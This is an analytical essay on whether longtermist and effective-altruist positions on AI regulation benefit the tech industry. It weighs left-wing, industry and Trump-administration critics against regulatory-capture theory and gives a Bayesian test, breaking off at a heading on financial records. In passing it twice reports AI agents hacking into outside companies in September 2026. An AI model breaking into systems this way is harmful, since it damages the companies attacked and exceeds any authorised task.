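# Have longtermist positions on AI policy served or opposed the tech industry?

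## The charge against longtermism and who makes it

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Most people who hold it belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. Nolan and Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) traces EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The movement's early causes were poverty and factory farming. Later a large part of it turned to threats to human survival, above all from AI, and technology fortunes paid for much of that work.

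Philosophers and campaigners on the left say that longtermism serves the technology industry. Some venture investors and engineers say so too, but they differ from the left on who benefits. Since September 2026, Trump administration officials have said nearly the opposite, that effective altruism (EA) hinders American AI.

### From future people to AI

MacAskill's case has three premises, which the media scholar Asher Kessler lists in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time* (2024): future people have moral worth, there could be very many of them, and we have a moral duty to benefit them. To support the first premise, MacAskill points to things people already do, such as marking nuclear waste for later generations. He and his Oxford colleague Hilary Greaves have suggested that 10^45 people could live in the Milky Way, assuming that humanity settles other planets and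 may one day include minds running on computers.

They don't need a figure that large, though. Suppose only 10^14 people are still to come. Lowering the near-term chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then be worth as much as saving a million lives, because 10^-8 × 10^14 = 10^6. Émile P. Torres, once a visiting scholar at a Cambridge centre that studies such risks and now a fierce critic, went through this calculation with some horror in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs in 2021. The calculation assumes that bringing a new person into existence is as good as saving someone already alive, which many philosophers deny. It also assumes that somebody can tell which actions change the probability by one part in a hundred million.

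In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary distinguishes a weak version of longtermism, which treats the long-run future as *a* moral priority, from a strong version, which treats it as *the* priority. She notes that MacAskill defended the weak version in his bestseller *What We Owe the Future* and the strong one in scholarly work with Greaves.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term existential risk in 2002 for a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Kessler points out that, on this view, a civilisation that survives but never gets past its present technology has lost nearly as much as one that dies out. That idea can encourage people who build advanced technology. It also means that nobody can tell from longtermism alone whether AI development should speed up or slow down.

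Many longtermists focus on AI because of estimates of its risks and benefits. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent machines at 1 in 10 and from climate change at 1 in 1,000. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with the right goals would also remove or reduce most other dangers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the tradition's main donors, expected the danger from AI "in the next 10 or 50 years".

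By this stage, the ethics matters little. Anyone who believes Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 has enough reason to want rules on AI without considering the distant future, because everyone now alive would die. A longtermist who thinks the figure is a hundred times too high will probably work on pandemics instead. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and few of them can be longtermists. So there is a rival explanation for what longtermists ask of governments, the independence hypothesis, which holds that their positions follow from beliefs about risk, regardless of which company gains.

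EA is broader than this. The essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists its main causes as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks and "meta", meaning work on the movement itself. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) complains that the public now judges EA by its loudest minority, and writes that many members, even in AI safety, do not think AI will kill everyone.

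### Which groups, and which industry

Critics often treat philosophers, donors and advocacy groups as a single group. Bostrom, Ord, MacAskill and Greaves wrote the arguments, mostly at Oxford. Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and, until his fraud came to light, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for much of the work that followed. Advocacy groups write open letters, support bills and talk to legislators.

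Oxford's Global Priorities Institute published Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* as a working paper in 2021, and that paper is the only work of the institute that Crary cites. Neither her article nor her 2026 talk on philosophers and AI companies names a bill on which the institute took a side. A critic can fairly hold the institute responsible for an argument, but evidence that it lobbied would have to come from other sources.

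An organisation can reasonably be called longtermist if it states longtermist aims or gets most of its money from donors who do, though some groups that fit this definition reject the label. The clearest cases are the grantmakers Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), which Moskovitz co-founded, and Longview Philanthropy, along with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Tallinn's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Critics also count the Future of Life Institute, a US advocacy group that Tallinn helped to found, as longtermist. Classifying others, such as the Center for AI Safety, which organised a one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, requires checking their grant records.

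Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is harder to classify. Kessler writes that Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried supplied much of its initial funding. *Time* found deep EA ties among its early staff and funders, as Scribner reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026), though neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, identifies as an effective altruist. But Anthropic sells a product and answers to investors, so it belongs with the companies, and a position that helps it counts as helping industry.

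The tech industry also includes groups with different interests. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI train models that are among the most capable of their time, and most proposed safety rules apply directly to them. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, sell to any developer who can pay and lose sales when governments restrict exports. Cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Google) rent out data centres. Venture investors own shares in many young firms. Start-ups often build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and a fixed compliance cost hurts them more than it hurts large companies. Some companies, most obviously Google, belong to several of these groups.

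These interests publicly diverged in September 2026, after AI agents hacked outside companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk called for slower development, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were trying to win over the public with a more positive message, as Curi and Caputo report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026).

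### Critics on the left

Crary holds that an uncritical attitude to existing political and economic institutions is "part of longtermism's philosophical DNA", and she traces it to a method longtermists took from effective altruism. Effective altruists compare actions by the wellbeing they produce, as if from no particular standpoint. People who protest against racism or the treatment of Indigenous groups object to structures with a history, and nobody can recognise that kind of wrong without knowing the history. Crary argues that effective altruists will therefore keep recommending measures that fit inside the present economy, which will appeal to donors who grew rich in it. On climate change, she says, Ord and MacAskill discuss clean energy, geoengineering and emissions agreements but leave out the social change that billionaires would find repugnant.

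None of this requires bad faith, and Crary grants that many longtermists, including donors, are sincere. MacAskill writes in his bestseller that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, which the philosopher Regina Rini took as evidence that he is "no corporate shill". Crary calls it empty rhetoric, because the remedy he recommends is donating to effective non-profits. She may be right, but if a call to close an oil company does not count against her thesis, it is hard to think of a statement that would, so what longtermists do about actual bills is a better test.

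Crary extends this argument to AI in her 2026 talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. She calls longtermism the main ideological tool AI companies use to launder their reputations, because longtermists treat artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in all or most domains) as humanity's most important philanthropic project. She also disputes the usual account of longtermism's origins, saying its ideas circulated on Californian mailing lists in the 1990s among transhumanists, who want technology to lift people beyond their biological limits, long before MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017.

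The kinship with Silicon Valley looks real, but it does not settle who gains from a given policy today. The same talk includes an awkward example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and a veteran of those mailing lists, who wants the United States to halt AI research and destroy rogue data centres from the air. No AI company has asked for that. Crary also doubts that language models will become agents in any full sense. She means something philosophically demanding by agency, but her doubt had become a weak reason for calm about the risk by September, when agents were breaking into companies.

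Torres was blunter in a 2021 article, arguing that longtermism appeals to the rich because it tells them "exactly what they want to hear": that they may neglect global poverty and any climate change that isn't runaway, and that they are better people for doing so. A year later, the political scientist Dave Karpf wrote in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* that Musk and the investor Peter Thiel were using longtermists as "intellectual cover".

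By 2026 Torres had a more specific target, Anthropic. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls the company "basically an EA organization" whose IPO will send billions of dollars into effective altruism. Two months later, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead. The 2026 charge at least has a mechanism, which the 2021 article lacked, since people who expect money from a company's shares have a reason to care about their price.

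Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI, makes a different objection. When Musk and other technologists signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a pause in training large models, she said that its focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute, *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*). She was referring to the dominance of Google and Microsoft, the jobs of creative workers and inflated claims about products. She has also said that people like Altman "position accountability right out into the future" (AI Now Institute, *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*). In September 2026 her co-director Amba Kak said that doomsday warnings let AI companies pose as the only ones able to solve problems they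 had created (AI Now Institute, *How the bad science of AI doomerism is good for big business*). These claims about where attention goes can be measured, but Myers West and Kak offer no measurement.

A related complaint is about how strict the rules are. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* cites a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the language of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that large AI companies had designed in the United States. The juxtaposition is telling, but it doesn't show whether she would have wanted stricter rules if nobody had mentioned extinction.

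### Critics in the industry

In 2023 some of the loudest objections came from people who build and finance AI. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", as Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*. He compared the politics of AI to Prohibition, when Baptists and bootleggers both wanted alcohol to be illegal, an analogy from the economist Bruce Yandle. Longtermists fit the role of the Baptists because they sincerely believe what they say, while others profit.

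Andreessen said that to clear the barrier, a firm would need many lawyers and policy staff, former officials on the payroll and long compliance checklists, which start-ups could not afford. He thought open-source developers would fare even worse, because some policymakers wanted to ban their work outright. He cited as a precedent the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law that followed the 2008 crisis. In his view, lobbyists largely wrote it and it left the giant banks in place. His firm declined to say which AI companies he meant.

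Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team who once taught Altman, made the accusation that autumn. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) reports that he told an Australian newspaper the biggest technology companies were hoping to trigger strict regulation with the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct". Neither Ng nor Andreessen could point to a particular law. Andreessen was not necessarily wrong, but he also had a stake, since his firm invests in start-ups and he sat on the board of Meta, one of the biggest technology companies.

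### The government's attack in 2026

In mid-September 2026, days after several AI executives had called for a slowdown, the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations would handicap the United States against its competitors. President Trump told Huang that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". Scribner, who collected these remarks, attributes the administration's position to fear of losing the AI race to China. Nolan and Forlini cite another worry, that a slowdown could sink a stock market held up by AI shares.

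A memo by a Trump political adviser who does not work at the White House then circulated there. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that the adviser accuses EA of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and, under the label "The Anthropic knot", names both Amodeis among the people who built the network. Anthropic has meanwhile been distancing itself from EA. The adviser also complains that effective altruists rank "future hypothetical people over the living", a complaint shared by Crary and Karpf, who agree with the White House about very little. Wang (2026) took up the theme in a student newspaper in October, alleging in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that political committees, philanthropies and research groups had run a premeditated campaign for a government-imposed slowdown.

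This left the older critics in an odd position. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) still argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their oligarchy, but opens by describing the movement's "blood feud" with the White House. The administration has its own allies in the industry. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, describes a durable marriage of convenience between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley, and Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses Sacks, a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments, of steering policy to benefit the industry.

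### Whom longtermism is supposed to serve

Suppose longtermist groups campaign for a law that makes frontier developers test their models and publish safety plans. Andreessen and Ng would expect the largest companies to welcome it and start-ups to be hurt. AlgorithmWatch would expect it to be weakened into a voluntary code. Sacks would expect it to pass, be binding, and make American companies lose their lead, while Torres would look first at how it benefited Anthropic. These critics cannot all be right about the same law, because a voluntary code keeps nobody out of a market, so the complaints about cartels and feeble rules cannot both hold. Other complaints can be true together. A rule that shuts out start-ups might well suit Anthropic, and talk of extinction might crowd out other subjects whatever Congress passes. Different laws could also bear out different critics, which is a reason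 to go through them one at a time.

The accusations fall into four types, which differ in who is supposed to gain and how. The entry-barrier accusation is that longtermists promote rules that shield the largest companies from smaller rivals. The weak-rule accusation is that their work leads to voluntary or weak rules instead of binding ones. The distraction accusation is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now. The single-company accusation is that longtermist positions favour one company tied to the movement, usually Anthropic.

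## What the theory of regulatory capture predicts

All four accusations assume that some company benefits from a rule or from the lack of one. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, published a theory about this in 1971, and other economists have been correcting it since. The theory can turn a complaint about longtermism into a prediction about a bill. Some of Stigler's successors also complained that their field accepted claims of capture on weak evidence, and their standards of proof are as useful as the theory.

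### Why an industry might want rules

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", contrary to the traditional view that governments regulate to protect the public. An industry can use the government's coercive power to get a subsidy, keep out new competitors, suppress substitutes (as butter producers would like to do with margarine) or fix prices. Subsidies attract new firms that share the money, so established firms tend to prefer controls on entry. Stigler noted that the board regulating American airlines had not let a new trunk carrier start since 1938.

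The public puts up with this because each person loses little. Oil import quotas cost Americans about $5 billion a year in Stigler's day, but no single driver had nearly as much reason to study them as the oil companies did. Small, organised groups do fight policies that hurt them. Stigler tested this against the weight limits that states had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Limits were higher in states with many farm trucks, and in states where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These two factors and road quality explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

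Stigler argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, because legislators consider the number of firms as well as their size. This fits badly with the entry-barrier accusation. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. So it is ordinary for a legislature to exempt small AI developers, and the exemption alone is little evidence of who lobbied for the bill.

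Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though it is now commonly associated with him. A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory, grants that rules may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and a big company can bear that cost more easily than a small one. The Dodd-Frank banking law, which Andreessen cites as a precedent, led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman's version is the more useful one for AI, since a safety law could be worth having and still help Google.

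### Bootleggers and Baptists

Andreessen borrowed his comparison with Prohibition from Bruce Yandle. In 1976 Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to find companies burdened by costly rules, but some feared he would get rid of the rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this with the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers like them because they can sell alcohol when nobody else may.

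*Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) adds that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. A bootlegger wants bars closed on Sunday but would oppose a ban on Sunday drinking. An investigator can therefore look for signs of bootleggers' influence in the details of a rule. Yandle's examples include grandfather clauses, stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and rules that prescribe a particular technology instead of setting a target and letting firms find the cheapest way to meet it. His main case is the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments, which required new coal-fired power stations to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Producers of dirty eastern coal and most environmental groups welcomed the requirement.

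Firms can profit even from rules that restrict them. To protect the northern spotted owl, the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land. Owl protection also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging, timber prices rose sharply, and the company's profit rose 81% in a year. Looking only at Weyerhaeuser's compliance costs would miss this gain.

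The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory to AI. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, and casts them as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It argues that quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen about 80% since 2023 and new entrants have matched leading firms, which gives large developers a motive to seek government protection from competition. It adds that developers have the opportunity, because lawmakers who don't understand the technology depend on them for advice. R Street doesn't name a law that a developer obtained this way. It recommends private governance in place of regulation.

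A longtermist could fully satisfy the independence hypothesis and still be a Baptist whose support is useful to industry, so evidence of sincerity does not answer Andreessen. Answering him requires finding out whether large developers wanted the rule and gained from it, and whether longtermists kept supporting it when its details changed to those developers' disadvantage.

### When a rule pays a company that has to obey it

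A company may accept a cost if its rivals suffer more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that this is profitable only if the price the company can charge rises by more than its own average cost. They found the strategy more credible than selling below cost to ruin a competitor, because the company gives up no profit in the meantime and the rival does not have to leave the market.

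A hypothetical AI company with $10 billion in revenue and a 40% profit margin must spend $50 million a year to comply with a safety law. If the law brings it customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales, so it profits from the law only if new sales exceed $125 million (50 ÷ 0.4), or 1.25% of revenue. If the company can instead charge more for what it already sells, the whole increase is profit, and the threshold falls to 0.5%.

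Neither figure looks demanding, but the money has to come from somewhere. If the developers too small to bear the law sell $500 million a year between them, the company must pick up a quarter of their business merely to break even, in competition with every other large firm that survived. For a pure price rise, Salop and Scheffman's condition shows how much harm the rivals must suffer. Their model has one dominant firm with market share σ and a fringe of small ones. The strategy pays if

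ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)] > ΔAC

where ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of supplying one more unit, ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, ε measures how sharply buyers cut their purchases when the price goes up, and εₛ measures how sharply the small firms expand. With σ = 0.5, ε = 1 and εₛ = 2, the bracket equals 2, so only half of the rivals' extra cost passes into the price. The imaginary company, whose costs rose by 0.5% of the price, gains if its rivals' costs rise by more than 1% of it. With a 90% market share the bracket equals 6 and the figure becomes 3%, because a tiny fringe has little effect on the price. If buyers can switch freely to something the law does not cover, ε becomes enormous and the gain vanishes.

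Writing a safety plan and testing a model before release cost about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Such fixed costs hardly change the cost of serving one more customer, so they affect prices mainly by driving firms out or keeping them out. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, observe that average cost determines whether a firm enters a market. A law that exempts every small developer hardly affects that decision, except for a start-up that expects to grow past the threshold soon. This weakens the accusation that such a law is an entry barrier. To benefit from higher prices, the companies would also need the law to cover open-weight models, because customers could otherwise avoid paying more by downloading one.

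Salop and colleagues concluded that if a rule is not a plausible way to raise rivals' costs, an investigator can rule out rent seeking, the pursuit of income through political favours. Ruling it out doesn't prove that the rule serves the public. They also stressed that rent seeking and the public interest can both explain the same rule.

Compliance costs can also differ among large developers. Suppose that one already runs every test a bill requires and would spend $5 million on extra paperwork, while a competitor of the same size would spend $50 million and release its next model a month late. The first company could benefit from this difference even if no start-up suffered, and this is the mechanism behind the single-company accusation. The competitor's delay is probably worth more to the first company than the $45 million difference in spending, which is small for a company with $10 billion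 in revenue.

### Influence without money

Longtermist groups may come to share an industry's outlook without anyone paying them to. James Kwak, a law professor, developed this idea to explain why American bank regulators did so much that banks wanted before the 2008 crisis. In 2003, for example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed rules that would override more state laws. It received over 2,700 comment letters, and most of those that were not form letters opposed the rules, but it refused to change the main point. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) argues that regulators absorb views through channels other than argument or self-interest. Kwak identified three such channels, according to ProMarket. People more readily adopt positions held by members of their own group, by those of higher status and by those they know socially.

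Longtermists have all three connections to parts of the AI industry, above all to Anthropic. A policy analyst whose friends work at a frontier developer may find that developer's account of a feasible safety test more convincing than a stranger's. Companies can also adopt ideas from longtermists, in which case a shared position shows that the movement influenced the industry.

Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, acknowledged that cultural capture is hard to distinguish from "plain old ideology". Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Friendship and belief usually favor the same policy, so the informative cases are those in which a group's beliefs about risk call for a policy that its friends' employer opposes.

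### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and that industry produced by influencing policymakers through particular mechanisms. Under this definition, neither a bad law that no company lobbied for nor a good law that companies wanted is capture. According to the paper, most people who discuss capture in AI mean only Stigler's case, in which big firms ask for strict rules to block newcomers. The paper's definition also covers companies that lobby for weak rules or none, which most of the experts interviewed for it considered the greater danger.

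Wei and colleagues also distinguish direct influence on officials from indirect influence through academics, think tanks or the media. Critics who call longtermists a front for AI companies are alleging indirect influence, so they need to show both that a company influenced a group and that the group influenced the law. Grants and shareholdings can be evidence of the first, but a company may have funded a group that had no effect on the law.

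Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, demand more. They want evidence that the industry intended to push a rule away from the public interest and acted on that intention, and they call the mere fact that it benefited "deeply insufficient". Somebody who claims capture should

- offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn,
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry,
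- show that the industry's deliberate action plausibly caused an appreciable part of that move.

They admit that this will miss some real capture, but think that scholars now diagnose it too often. Nearly any rule makes somebody richer, so a search for winners will almost always find some, a problem the economist Roger Noll called "the lurking danger of tautology". They also discuss an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to keep the new federal railway commission, since it could be of "great use to the railroads". Historians have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, though Olney was only making a prediction. A speech in which an AI executive welcomes regulation is about equally weak evidence of capture.

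Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no rule, from weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefits without cancelling them. The distinction matters because critics in the industry often present capture as a reason to have no rule. A safety law with one clause that favours Google may be weakly captured, and the remedy is to fix the clause. They also note that labour unions or activists can capture a regulation by valuing something more than the public does, which is in effect Sacks's complaint about effective altruists.

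The public interest remains the hardest part to define. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests using what Congress wrote into a statute as the standard. That works for an agency that ignores its own law, but hardly for AI, where the dispute is mostly about what the law should be. It is easier to judge whether a measure served the industry, since that requires only evidence of who wanted the measure and who gained from it.

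AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* uses a looser test. The researchers listed 27 patterns of corporate capture, looked for them in 100 articles about four events between 2023 and 2025 (the final EU AI Act negotiations and three AI summits), and found 249 cases. The cases are a useful catalogue of how companies behave, but a case can fit a pattern without having changed any policy, so the count cannot show how often the companies succeeded.

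A passage in AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes a stronger case for the weak-rule accusation. It argues that philanthropic and government interest in existential risk ended up strengthening governments' ties to the tech industry, and that most of the resulting efforts have been voluntary and led by industry. For example, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, helped set validation standards for the British and American AI safety institutes. This describes a result and who took part in it, but meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard would also require evidence that stricter rules were on offer and that talk of existential risk helped companies avoid them.

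### Why safety rules may be easy to capture

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (AI & Society), Metcalf (2025) calls AI safety a field with "enormous potential" for capture, by which he means powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. His warning therefore fits the accusations about entry barriers and single companies better than the one about weak rules. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper, the danger comes from technical complexity, high stakes and the concentration of power in a few large firms.

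Each of these has a plausible mechanism. Legislators who cannot judge a safety test must ask somebody who can, and most such people work for the companies. When voters fear a catastrophe, they tolerate expensive rules and may not ask who pays. Stigler conjectured that firms in more concentrated industries can invest more in campaigning for legislation, because none of them can easily leave the others to pay for it.

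All three also help companies that want no rules. Their engineers can tell a legislator that a test is impractical, their lobbyists can argue that the stakes of losing to China are even higher, and a few rich firms can organise against a bill as easily as for one. Metcalf's argument is a good reason to read a safety bill's clauses carefully, but it gives little help in predicting whether the largest developers will try to pass the bill or defeat it.

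### Predictions for seven kinds of policy

The table shows what we would expect longtermist groups to do if each accusation is true, and what we would expect under the independence hypothesis. Licensing means that a developer needs government permission to train or release a frontier model. Liability means that people harmed by such a model can sue. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The last column marks predictions that two or more accounts share.

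| Policy | Entry-barrier version | Weak-rule version | Distraction version | Single-company version | Independence hypothesis | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Support, for developers of every size | Oppose; prefer voluntary commitments | Support if it covers only catastrophes | Support if the company already meets the terms | Support for the riskiest models | Entry-barrier and independence, apart from scope |
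| Liability | Prefer detailed standards to lawsuits | Oppose | Support for catastrophes only | Support only in a form the company accepts | Support, even if every developer objects | Entry-barrier and weak-rule |
| Thresholds that exempt small developers | Oppose, or set them very low | Support, set very high | Support | Support if rivals bear more of the cost | Support, set where the danger begins | All except entry-barrier |
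| Open-weight models | Restrict at every size | Leave alone | No prediction | Restrict, if the company's own models are closed | Restrict only the most capable | Entry-barrier and single-company |
| Chip exports | Support controls | Oppose controls, or accept loopholes | No prediction | Support controls, if the company sells no chips | Support controls | Entry-barrier, single-company and independence |
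| Preemption | Unclear | Support, with little federal law in its place | Support if rules on catastrophe survive | Support once federal terms suit the company | Oppose unless federal rules are as strict | Weak-rule and distraction, in part |
| Antitrust | Oppose cases against large developers | Oppose | Stay silent | Oppose cases against the company | No clear view, except to allow joint safety work | Entry-barrier and weak-rule |

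A critic might fill in some cells differently, which would also be a testable claim. On liability, Yandle argued that companies in a national market cannot build a cartel around judge-made law, because judges are unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down. Large firms also have more for a plaintiff to take, while a start-up can go bankrupt instead of paying. So the theory predicts that a company wanting a barrier to entry will ask for a detailed regulatory code and try to keep the courts out.

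The entry-barrier version does not clearly predict whether established firms will support preemption. Yandle expects them to want one uniform federal standard. But fifty different state laws burden a start-up more than they burden Google, so a company trying to raise its rivals' costs might be happy to keep them. A longtermist group's opposition to preemption therefore counts against the weak-rule version but is almost no evidence for or against Andreessen's entry-barrier version.

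The independence hypothesis yields no firm prediction on antitrust. Someone worried about AI might prefer a few developers that a government can watch, or might fear the power those few would hold. Support for an antitrust exemption that lets competitors share safety research fits this hypothesis, but also fits a wish to protect the companies.

Chip export controls do little to distinguish the accounts, because only the weak-rule version predicts opposition. The controls help American developers by weakening foreign competitors, and they appeal to people who fear an uncontrolled race because they limit the places where someone can train a frontier model. Small-developer thresholds are a better test of Andreessen's accusation, since only his account predicts that longtermists will resist them. Liability rules best distinguish the independence hypothesis from the other accounts, particularly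 if every large developer opposes the bill.

The column for the distraction version has the fewest entries because that version is more about what people discuss than how they vote. A group could take the right side on all seven subjects and still crowd out debate on discrimination in hiring. Testing the distraction version requires measures of news coverage, hearings or readers' attention.

### Which measures to count

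Either side of this argument can find examples to support it. A critic can cite an extinction statement that AI executives signed, and a defender can cite a bill that the same executives fought. Carpenter and Moss complain that early capture scholars leaned on "especially juicy tidbits" from the historical record, and people writing about longtermism do the same.

The remedy is to choose the sample before looking at the results. A reasonable sample would include every bill, regulation, executive order and formal code of practice since the start of 2023 on which at least one longtermist group and at least two large developers took recorded positions, whether the measure passed or failed. A recorded position is a signed letter, testimony, a lobbying disclosure or a published statement about that particular measure, not about regulation in general. Requiring two developers makes it possible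 to see whether the companies disagreed, which is necessary for testing the single-company version.

Whoever applies the rule should record positions twice, when the measure is introduced and when it reaches its final decision. If a developer drops its opposition after legislators remove the penalties and the longtermist group still supports the measure, that supports the weak-rule version. If the group withdraws its support, that is some evidence of its independence. Private letters should count for more than public speeches when both are available because, as Wei and colleagues note, many companies that endorse regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

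This rule biases the sample. It leaves out measures that companies stopped before anyone wrote a letter, which may be their greatest successes. It also leaves out subjects on which longtermists said nothing, although that silence is much of what critics on the left object to. And if groups file letters mainly on contested bills, the sample will make longtermists and companies look more opposed to each other than they are.

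### How far one bill should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule determines how much evidence should shift a belief. The odds on a hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence was under that hypothesis than under its rival.

Suppose someone thinks capture and independence are equally likely, and then a longtermist group backs a bill that the largest developers oppose. A captured group might do this one time in ten, perhaps to protect its reputation, while an independent group might do it six times in ten. The odds of capture would then fall from 1 to 1 × (0.10 ÷ 0.60) = 1/6, a probability of about 14%. Someone who started out 80% confident of capture would end at 40%.

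Had the group stayed out of the fight, the odds of capture would have risen to 0.90 ÷ 0.40 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. The probabilities after each outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome was, must average to the starting 50%. The chance beforehand that the group would back the bill is 35%, and 0.35 × 14.3% + 0.65 × 69.2% comes to 50%. So nobody can consistently hold that backing the bill and not backing it would each support the charge.

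A vague accusation can break this rule unnoticed. If "longtermism serves the industry" means that strict rules shield incumbents from competitors, lenient rules let companies off, and silence is a distraction, then every action fits. The accusation gives no reason to expect one action more than another, so the probability that a group backs the bill if the accusation is true might as well be 60%, the same as if the group were independent. The ratio is then 1, and the odds stay even after one such bill or a hundred. The accusation could still be true, but lawmaking would never provide evidence for or against it.

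These probabilities are judgements. If capture gave a 30% chance of backing the bill instead of 10%, the same event would lower the probability of capture only to 33%. The different accusations also need to be assessed separately. For example, the largest developers might oppose a bill that one company with ties to the movement supports. Suppose the entry-barrier version, the single-company version and independence each start at one third, and the group's support for the bill had a 10% chance under the entry-barrier version and 60% under the other two. That support would then lower the entry-barrier version to about 8% and raise the other two to 46% each. Distinguishing between those two would require the group's position on a measure that this company opposed.

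Repeated support for similar bills adds little evidence against capture. Three independent bills like the first would lower the probability of capture from 50% to under half a percent, since the odds would fall to 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/216. But legislators copy one another's bills, and the same groups and lobbyists send the same letters. Once a group has backed a bill in one state, it will probably back a near-copy in the next, whatever its motives. If the chance that it backs the copy is 80% under capture and 95% under independence, that support lowers the probability of capture only from 14% to 12%. Support for three versions of one bill should therefore count as little more than support for one. Support for a bill on a different subject that would hurt different companies is much better evidence.

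## Financial records: grants, company shares and election spending

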